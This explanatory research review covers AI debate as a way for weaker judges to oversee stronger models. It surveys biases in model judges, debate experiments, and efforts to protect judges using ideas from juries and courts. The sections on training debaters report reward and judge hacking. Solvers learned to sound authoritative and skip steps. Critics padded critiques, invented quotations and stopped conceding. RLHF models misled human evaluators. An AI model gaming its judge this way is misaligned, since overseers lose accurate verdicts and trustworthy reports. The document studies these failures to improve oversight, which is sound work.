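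In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five models, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, that test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. When Mikhailov and colleagues used answers that differed, one of the five models, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 0.19 on a similar scale.

Verbosity bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may be better. People chose the longer answer in 60.2% of the PRIMEAPE comparisons, and models chose it in 64.9%. In ratings of overall quality, models and people hardly differed when the answers were of similar length, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, models favoured it by 9.1 points more than people did. Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without giving the judge a good reason to prefer either version. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the longer version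 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one by 12 points.

Formatting had a larger effect than either. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that formatting could help a debater much more with a model judge than with a human one.

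### A preference for familiar work

Models also tend to favour their own answers or those of related models. Mikhailov and colleagues found a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points, relative to human annotators and unrelated judges, in nine of twelve combinations of judge and writer. The preference doesn't always extend to related models. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4, a model from the same company, by 7.0.

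When two copies of one model debate, self-preference should help both equally. Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because the debaters and the judge may all overlook the same mistake. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. In more than half of those cases, though, the models made the fairly mild error of picking a winner where the annotator had called a tie.

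A model's explanation of its verdict does little to help people spot its mistakes. The explanations for wrong verdicts defended them coherently. People who read only these explanations could tell which verdict the model had reached 87% of the time, and they inferred the correct verdict 2% of the time.

### How much does the advocate matter?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested something closer to a debate. Four models wrote arguments for both parties in 15 appeals on which the court's own judges had disagreed. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of time to reason, then decided the cases. Advocates were assigned to parties at random, so an advocate's success could not come from having better cases.

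The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. As in student tournaments, skill can make a large difference when a question has good arguments on both sides. But Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge that hardly responds to skill may be unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones, and may be choosing at random or by position.

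### The second speaker, and the judge's presumed opinions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether to look up answers during an online exam. They asked four models for their own views on 300 questions and kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed the same when they reworded the question. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

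When the debaters took turns, the second speaker tended to win. Each pair of models held 290 debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and more than 162 only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The researchers call this a bias in the judge, but some of the extra wins could be deserved, because the second speaker reads the opponent's latest argument before replying and nobody answers the second speaker's last one. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports a related weakness in models ranking the arguments in a debate, which struggled more with the earliest ones.

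Before choosing a side, the debaters read a description of the judge that was written to clash with their own view. For instance, a debater that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. All four models often switched to the side the described judge would favor, and they switched much less often without a description (p < 0.0001). The described judge did not exist, however, and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters will try to please a judge without being trained to, but not that pleasing the judge works.

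All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with them. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same answer 84.5% of the time on average, whichever debater argued for it. Random verdicts would have done so about 58% of the time. If most models would answer that cheating in an exam is wrong, a debater defending its own view is usually also defending the judge's. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's own views, so both explanations remain possible.

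A different model, GPT-5-chat, then compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view. It rated those against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each), even though such arguments did worse in debates. Debaters may have to work harder to defend an answer that other models reject, and these arguments did contain more examples and more attacks on the opponent. Scoring debaters on the apparent quality of their arguments could therefore reward the side arguing against its own view.

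### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate when the judge can see the whole problem, a setting in which Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few examples. One model, the proposer, gives an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and the two exchange further arguments. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

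Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The percentages of answers that each participant misjudged were:

| Debater / judge | Task | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 9% | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 22% | 37% | 30% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 11% | 22% | 20% | 12% |
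| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 20% | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 24% | 25% | 24% | 22% |

The Gemini pairing shows where the improvement came from. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, solved 12.5%. Flash's mistakes over the 120 puzzles were:

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
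|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16 | 13 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 22 | 1 |
| Answer and the critic's opening | 11 | 0 |
| Full debate | 10 | 0 |

The proposer's answers varied between versions, so small differences in the results mean little. The proposer's defence seems to have helped Flash recognise right answers while making wrong ones more convincing. The critic removed about half of those false acceptances. Everything the two debaters said after the critic's opening changed only one verdict. Compared with consultancy, debate in the other two successful pairings also mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, and later exchanges added almost nothing.

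Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must classify answers better than the unaided judge. In the Gemini pairing, the critic misjudged 11 answers and the unaided judge 29, whereas in the two unsuccessful pairings the critic had little or no advantage. Second, the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it as testimony. In the successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but 31% in debate.

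Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In one, the Qwen3.5-35B judge re-ran the examples supplied with the problem and approved faulty code. After the critic explained that the code accepted impossible inputs, the judge tried a new input and found the fault. In the other, a critic warned gpt-oss-20B that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence.

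### How firm is the explanation?

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are very few. A random ranking of the five would put the three successful ones on top one time in ten. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. Another language model decided which verdicts counted as involving real checking, and no human reviewed its decisions.

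Debate helps more when the judge does worse without a critic. On the researchers' main score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pairing. The lead fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and to 3.3 when the judge had the original instructions but was as strong as the debaters. In both cases the lead shrank because scores after consultancy rose, while scores after debate hardly changed.

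The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds mathematics problems and finds that debate beats consultancy in five of eight pairings. The gpt-oss models, which had not benefited on code, did benefit on mathematics. Their judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but it scored 0.750 when given only the answer. For that pairing, debate just undid the harm that the proposer's defence had caused.

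The update also weakens the second condition, because it suggests that judges may largely be accepting the critic's claims without checking them. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which could account for some of the drop. Even so, a judge that checked each claim should depend less on the critic being right.

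One commenter objected that this setup is a grader with extra help rather than adversarial debate. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. The researchers accept that description and say they want to test adversarial versions too. Their critics rejected correct answers in 1% to 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. A critic with a reason to oppose every answer would presumably raise many more false objections, and a judge that accepted them without checking would then reject correct answers.

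### Which findings apply to people?

Order effects can run in opposite directions in human and model judges. Human judges favored the first speaker in the detective debates that Liu and colleagues ran, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the second. The direction also varies between models. A strong preference for formatting seems to occur mainly in models, and a model's preference for its own family's writing has no direct equivalent in human judges. Humans and models are more likely to share a preference for length, since people also chose the longer answer more often than not, though some of those answers will have been better.

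A model's overall response to debate also doesn't predict a person's. Carro and colleagues tested people and models on the same set of debates. People became more accurate, while model judges given wrong beliefs improved in some cases and got worse in others. A debate can supply facts that models already have but people lack, so a model's failure to improve may be weak evidence of how a person would do.

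There is better evidence that hearing only one side can mislead judges, because this happened with both model and human judges. The proposer's defence led Gemini 3 Flash to accept more wrong answers, and in the COVID-19 experiment, a lone consultant persuaded many people to abandon correct answers. In both cases, much of debate's advantage came from an opponent who prevented these errors.

It is also plausible that people benefit only from a critic who knows more than they do and whose claims they check. But nobody has tested people under this condition, and when models were tested under it, their critics were free to agree and had not been trained to win.

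## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win?

In most experiments so far, researchers told the debaters how to argue or picked their arguments from a handful of attempts. In the original proposal, debaters instead learn from the verdicts, which gives them far more chances to discover what sways the judge. Training debaters this way is therefore the hardest and most relevant test of the method.

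In an early success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The judge's accuracy rose by a modest 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain. However, the debaters' rebuttals seemed to contribute little.

### How to tell when a model is fooling its judge

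Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the intended task any better. Judge hacking is reward hacking in which the reward comes from a judge's verdict. Researchers can measure it on questions with known answers, as long as they don't use those answers in training.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small language models on school arithmetic problems, without an opposing debater. A model answered the problems, judged its own answers, and learned to write the kind it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation disappeared.

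Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. When models could reason, they started out right about 80% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less to gain from fooling the judge.

A rising acceptance rate can also have an innocent cause, since a model that improves deserves more approval. It therefore helps to track how well the judge tells right solutions from wrong ones. One measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

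MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FP count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, while TN and FN count the wrong and right ones that the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one who guesses scores about 0. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems both before and after training:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | All solutions accepted | MCC |
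|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% | 0.69 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92% | 0.29 |

The model's reward has risen by 23 points, although it solves no more problems than before. Its correct answers used to be accepted 90% of the time and its wrong answers 20%. Those rates are now 97% and 80%, so the advantage of being right has fallen from 70 points to 17. As this advantage shrinks, training rewards the model less for improving its mathematics.

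### Adding an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent prevents this. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. Each debate had three steps:

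1. A solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and judges whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times. If a share r of the votes favours the solver, the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25.

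The model learns from playing both roles, while the judge never changes. The judge alone solves about two-thirds of the problems. The model starts slightly below that and soon does better. For comparison, the researchers also trained one version of the model without a critic and another with an answer key instead of the judge.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The solver learned to sound authoritative, skip steps, and imitate the voice of other participants. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included such imitation. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

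With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and training on the answer key.

That percentage is less certain than it sounds, because the answer-key figure comes from a single training run. Sampling error in that run alone could put the true share anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is overconfident, because the calculation assumes repeated attempts at the same problem are independent.

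The more useful result is that accuracy held up after the peak. The researchers could find each peak only because they had the true answers. A developer who lacks those answers can't tell when to stop training, and without a critic would probably continue until the model got worse.

### The critic learns tricks too

This success depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Accuracy also collapsed, according to the team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The likely reason is that when a judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions both earn close to zero, so the solver can't learn to prefer the right ones.

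The critic also has the advantage of speaking second, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that went over 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

A word limit cuts useful criticism as well as padding. A critic that finds a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain why it changes the answer, so the limit could let some wrong solutions through. The honest debaters at OpenAI had a similar problem when they struggled to explain an ambiguity in 250 characters.

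The limit also didn't make the critic honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used capital letters and bold type for emphasis. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

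The judge was easier to fool when the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations and easily swayed this weaker judge. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had achieved with a critique alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from a reply. Elasky and colleagues had also found that later exchanges added almost nothing, but they did not train their debaters to exploit the judge.

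The DeepMind team is willing to tolerate some dishonesty from the critic. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic's job is to attack as hard as it can. This makes sense if the aim is a better solver, but the 2018 proposal had the broader aim that both debaters would learn to tell the truth. The patient asking about ibuprofen might get an answer from a system that had learned to withstand attacks, but she would have no reason to trust the critic if she read the debate.

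Another of the team's experiments suggests that an honest debater may know the answer and still fail to convince the judge. When the researchers trained the critic with the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to sway.

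### How can a fooled judge still improve the solver?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate and did better than one trained without a critic. But the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly regardless of their quality, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

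These two results are compatible because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most right solutions go unrewarded, but being right still raises the chance of acceptance by 25 points, so the solver keeps improving. But a stronger critic could push both figures to zero, eliminating the difference, which may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

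The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one judge stayed reliable. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their easier problems, so they restricted how long it could reason. Their critic must often have faced correct solutions, and could then win only by misleading the judge. DeepMind used harder problems, more capable models and strict word limits on critiques. The comparison therefore can't show that the word limits explain the result.

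In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models for prover-estimator debate and saw little improvement in either role, but the models were very small, with one to eight billion parameters.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it in 2026 by selecting from many attempts. Its main experiments used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored each pair. The researchers could calculate how often the chosen solution would be correct if, for example, the solver submitted the best of ten attempts and the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques. This let them strengthen one side without changing the other.

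On the programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge liked best lowered accuracy even as the judge's approval rose. Adding one ordinary critique per solution eliminated the drop in accuracy. Using the most damaging critique instead gave almost no further benefit, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique usually made little difference.

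A critique can also win for a bad reason. In one published example, a faulty program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tested it on a network of three points in a line, starting from the middle one, and claimed that the program's answer was 6 and the correct answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, but the judge's estimate still fell to zero.

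The program was indeed wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches an end, the second returns to the middle, and reaching the other end takes three more steps on average. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first, and it seems to have accepted a counterexample without checking it.

Arcadia's main result appears to conflict with DeepMind's. An ordinary critic was enough in Arcadia's study, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia selected among answers to a single question, while DeepMind trained its solver, which could then reuse a successful trick on later questions.

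DeepMind found signs that such tricks carry over easily. The solver's gains in judge approval transferred to new problems better than its gains from training on the answer key did. A critic that never changes may give the solver a second fixed target to exploit. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot detect tricks that work across many questions.

### Does the opponent or the word limit protect the judge?

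DeepMind's experiments come close to separating the two, because the team also tested a length limit without a critic. It told the solver to write its solution in numbered steps and limited the length of each step.

| | No length limit | Length limit |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Accuracy peaks at 72.6%, then falls | Accuracy peaks lower and falls faster |
| Critic trained with the solver | Critic wins almost every debate and accuracy collapses | Accuracy peaks at 74.7% and holds |

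The comparison is imperfect because the word limit applied to the solver in one case and to the critic in the other. It still suggests that the judge needs both a critic, to keep the solver from fooling the judge, and a word limit, to keep the critic from doing the same.

Length bias is unusually easy to control because a program can count words. A limit on false confidence or flattery would be much harder to write and enforce. The researchers could also tell that something was wrong without checking the true answers, because the critic started winning almost every debate. If a critic misled the judge in only one debate in twenty, a developer without an answer key might never notice.

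### What mathematics cannot show

A competition problem has one correct answer, which a capable judge can try to work out. Kenton and colleagues warn that on contested questions a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

Mathematics may have made debate look worse than it is, though. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic had exposed a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem. A good critique could be more useful on tasks where a single error is enough to make the answer wrong.

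The mathematics experiments also provide little evidence about standing bias. A model judge has no reason to want the answer to be 204 rather than 205, so the debaters had no such wish to exploit and relied on length, emphasis and false claims. A trained debater could exploit a patient's wish to hear that ibuprofen is safe, and these results don't show whether an opponent could stop it.

All these training experiments used models as judges. The best-known evidence about human judges comes from a model trained without an opponent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. Human evaluators approved of the model's answers more often after it was trained, although it was no better at the tasks, and they accepted more of its wrong answers.

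That evidence is disputed. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training on reading questions cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The system that supplied the rewards had no access to the stories either, so the model could get little reward except by sounding plausible. When the critics corrected these faults in one of the original settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

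The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training a model to win human approval gives it an incentive to mislead. Neither study included an opponent, so neither can show whether a trained opponent would protect people from a trained persuader or learn to mislead them too.

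## Can juries, instructions and rules protect the judge?

A developer who cannot find an unbiased judge might use several judges, instruct them better, or limit what debaters may do. Courts have long used all three methods, and psychologists have tested some of them.

### What a majority vote does to a bias

Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, so one judge's error says nothing about another's. The majority is right when all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which adds up to about 65%. The same arithmetic works in reverse when each judge is usually wrong:

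| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

A shared bias is the most likely reason judges would be wrong more than half the time. If most patients think anything sold without a prescription is harmless, a panel of patients will side with the reassuring adviser more reliably than a single patient would.

Judges with good average accuracy can have this problem on some questions. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A panel of seven is then right 97% of the time on the first kind of question and 3% on the second. Its overall accuracy is 66%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 67%. A dishonest debater who steers the debate towards the second kind of question would win 80% of the time with one judge and 97% of the time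 with the panel. This is a reason to choose jurors with different weaknesses, as Voudouris and colleagues proposed.

Real juries also talk before they vote. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found fewer than 30 studies that compared the biases of groups and individuals. Discussion strengthened some biases, weakened others and left the rest unchanged. Strengthening was the most common result, but there was no clear overall pattern.

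How groups turn initial opinions into a decision may partly explain why they are sometimes more biased than individuals and sometimes less. On matters of opinion, the initial majority usually wins. Suppose an irrelevant fact, such as a defendant's looks, raises the share of jurors who would convict from 40% to 60%. Juries of seven that follow the majority would convict 29% of the time without that fact and 71% with it, so a 20-point bias grows to 42 points. But if the evidence is so strong that the same fact only raises the share from 85% to 95%, the bias shrinks from 10 points to about one. Groups also tend to be less biased than individuals when someone can demonstrate the right answer, as in Wason's card-selection task.

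In an experiment by Kaplan and Miller (1978), mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was obnoxious than when the prosecutor was. After ten minutes of deliberation, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan attributed this to jurors discussing mostly legitimate evidence, which dilutes irrelevant impressions. However, the experimenters had made the evidence either very strong or very weak, and Kerr and colleagues point out that majority pressure alone would reduce the bias in such cases. If they are right, deliberation gives little protection in close cases, where a debate judge most needs it.

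Deliberation may even add bias. In an experiment by Robert MacCoun (1990), a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and 18 points among juries of four. Evenly split juries usually lean towards acquittal. In this experiment, every jury that began evenly split over an attractive defendant acquitted, but only 3 of 10 did when the defendant was unattractive. The sample of split juries is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a bias can affect which arguments win as well as how people first vote.

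*Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* found in experiments that majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones. UK AISI lists three methods as open research questions for AI oversight: pooling judges' verdicts, weighting them by confidence, and letting judges confer first.

### Better instructions

The simplest protection is to ask judges to be fair, but they may already think they are. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) argues that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One of its two experiments examined how people evaluate mixed evidence, which Lord and Lepper had studied with Lee Ross in 1979. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible helped less than telling them to ask whether they would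 have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

In biased assimilation, people apply a double standard, judging a study more harshly when they dislike its result. They can check for this by asking whether they would have raised the same objection if the study had found the opposite. A patient who dismisses a study linking ibuprofen to bleeding because it was small can ask whether she would have minded its size if it had found the tablets safe. An opponent who only supplies more evidence does not correct this double standard.

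A related technique works on anchoring. For *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had an experimenter take a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers. He suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, then asked for their own estimate. He told half of them that a friend thought his figure was too low (or too high) and asked what spoke against it. The average estimates, in marks, were:

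| | Suggested 2,800 | Suggested 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counter-arguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Giving counter-arguments removed two-thirds of the gap. Earlier researchers had tried offering prizes for accuracy or warning people about anchoring, but neither reduced the effect. The friend's opinion may have caused part of the reduction, since it was a hint in the other direction.

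In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of political events after seeing supposedly random numbers. Listing arguments moved their estimates in the direction of those arguments, but the high and low anchors still had about the same effect. Counter-arguments therefore seem to shift an estimate away from an anchor without removing the anchor's effect. In a debate, the opponent already makes counter-arguments, so asking the judge to think of some too may add little. Mussweiler and colleagues also note that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgment.

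### Telling jurors what to ignore

Trial judges often tell jurors to disregard something they have already heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such instructions do not fully remove the evidence's influence. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), drawn from a legal brief against relying on these instructions, quotes the 2006 paper's conclusion that the remaining effect was small but robust. For evidence against the defendant, instructions worked less well when they gave no reason or said only that the evidence had been obtained illegally.

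In an experiment in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, the trial judge's warning about misinformation made no difference, and 25% of participants did not remember receiving it.

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, added several measures to the standard instruction to disregard inadmissible evidence. Mock jurors promised in advance to disregard it, gave advice to future jurors, heard why the evidence was unreliable, and heard the defence question the prosecution's motives for mentioning it. Among 624 participants, those who received all these measures convicted less often than those who received only the standard instruction, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049). An overall comparison of the study's four groups found no significant difference.

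The result is also hard to interpret because the inadmissible evidence, an old conviction, had no detectable effect on verdicts, so there was no measurable bias for the package to remove. The package also included the defence lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak, which is itself an argument for acquittal.

Instructions can make jurors more cautious without making them more accurate. In 2012 New Jersey introduced a detailed jury instruction on mistaken eyewitnesses, including how a police officer can influence a witness's choice from a line-up. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people who watched a mock murder trial. The instruction cut convictions from 23% to 9% when the identification was weak, and from 26% to 12% when it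 was strong.

A teaching aid did better in an earlier experiment by Pawlenko and colleagues, which Papailiou and colleagues describe. With standard instructions, about 30% of mock jurors convicted whether the identification was strong or weak. After a 24-slide presentation on how to assess eyewitnesses, 55% convicted when the identification was strong and 16% when it was weak. The jurors read a short trial summary, so the lesson may have been easier to apply than it would be after a long trial. Still, a debate judge might gain more from learning how to check a particular kind of evidence than from a warning that debaters can mislead.

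### Checklists and written reasons

A checklist could stop a judge from overlooking an issue that neither debater stresses. *Right from the Start* (2011), from NCJFCJ, a US association of family court judges, describes an experiment with a checklist for early hearings about children who might go into foster care. The researchers randomly assigned judges in three cities to use the checklist or not. NCJFCJ later reported that judges with the checklist discussed more topics in their hearings. This is evidence that the checklist made hearings more thorough, but more discussion doesn't guarantee more accurate or less biased decisions.

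Jurors can also answer separate factual questions on a form instead of giving only an overall verdict. In *Diverging Decisions?*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) tested such forms in two mock defamation cases with 267 and 292 participants, and found that they made jurors less likely to side with the person suing. In the second case, the form also required reasons. These results show that structure can change verdicts, but not that it makes them more accurate. Separate questions could also do harm by breaking up the story that helps jurors understand the evidence.

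The timing of a judge's reasons may matter more than whether she gives any. Burd and colleagues describe research in which mock judges were less influenced by emotion if they wrote their reasons before deciding, while writing them afterwards made no difference. This fits the evidence on coherence shifts. Debate organisers could ask the judge to assess each disputed claim before reaching a verdict, although she may already favour one side by then.

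### Rules for the debaters

Rules of evidence are meant to keep harmful material from reaching the jury. American trial judges can exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that some material, such as the co-defendant's confession in that case, is too powerful for an instruction to counteract.

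In a debate, a similar rule would address induced bias from irrelevant or emotional appeals. The evidence for it is indirect. Inadmissible material affects verdicts, and instructions don't fully undo the effect. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* warns that an objection can make the material seem important, so removing it beforehand may be better than waiting for the opponent to object. This is easy in a written debate, since someone can check each speech before the judge reads it. That person should not be the judge, because trial judges often fail to ignore what they have excluded. But whoever checks the speeches could remove good arguments by mistake, or have the same biases as the judge.

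Checkable quotations mainly help when information is missing or invented. Michael, Khan and their colleagues used them in their successful debates, but also in the consultancies, so comparing the two formats doesn't measure how much the quotations contributed. A rule requiring them also depends on an opponent who can supply what a selective quotation leaves out.

Balancing the speaking order addresses order effects. In the additive model, suppose the evidence favours A by 0.5 and speaking first is worth 1.0. The judge should be 62% confident in A, but she will be 82% confident if A speaks first and 38% if B does. If half of a panel hears each order, the panel's average confidence is 60%, close to the 62% that the evidence supports.

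A single judge gets no such protection, because she hears the debate in only one order. One version of the test that Kovařík and Carey suggest would give two judges opposite orders. This would at least reveal some unreliable verdicts, although the judges might also disagree for other reasons. Reversing the order often changes model judges' verdicts, but the detective debates did not test this on people.

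### Which protections have faced a debate?

| Protection | Main problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Independent errors | Tested in debates, with a possible small gain for people |
| Discussion among judges | Errors that another judge can correct | Tested in debates, with no measurable gain for people |
| Word limits | Verbosity bias | Helped when debaters trained against a model judge |
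| Checkable quotations | Missing or invented evidence | Part of successful debates, but their separate effect is unclear |
| Balanced speaking order | Order effects | Tested mainly on model judges comparing answers |
| Considering the opposite | Double standards and anchoring | Borrowed from psychology experiments |
| Teaching aids, checklists and early reasons | Overlooked evidence and premature conclusions | Borrowed from courts and mock trials |
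| Excluding prejudicial material | Irrelevant or emotional appeals | Borrowed from courts |

Asking judges to consider the opposite would be one of the easiest borrowed protections to test. Researchers could record judges' opinions, show them all the same debates, and ask only half to consider how they would have treated each argument if it had favoured the other side. The sample would need to include judges who started with the right answer, since the exercise could lead some of them to abandon it.
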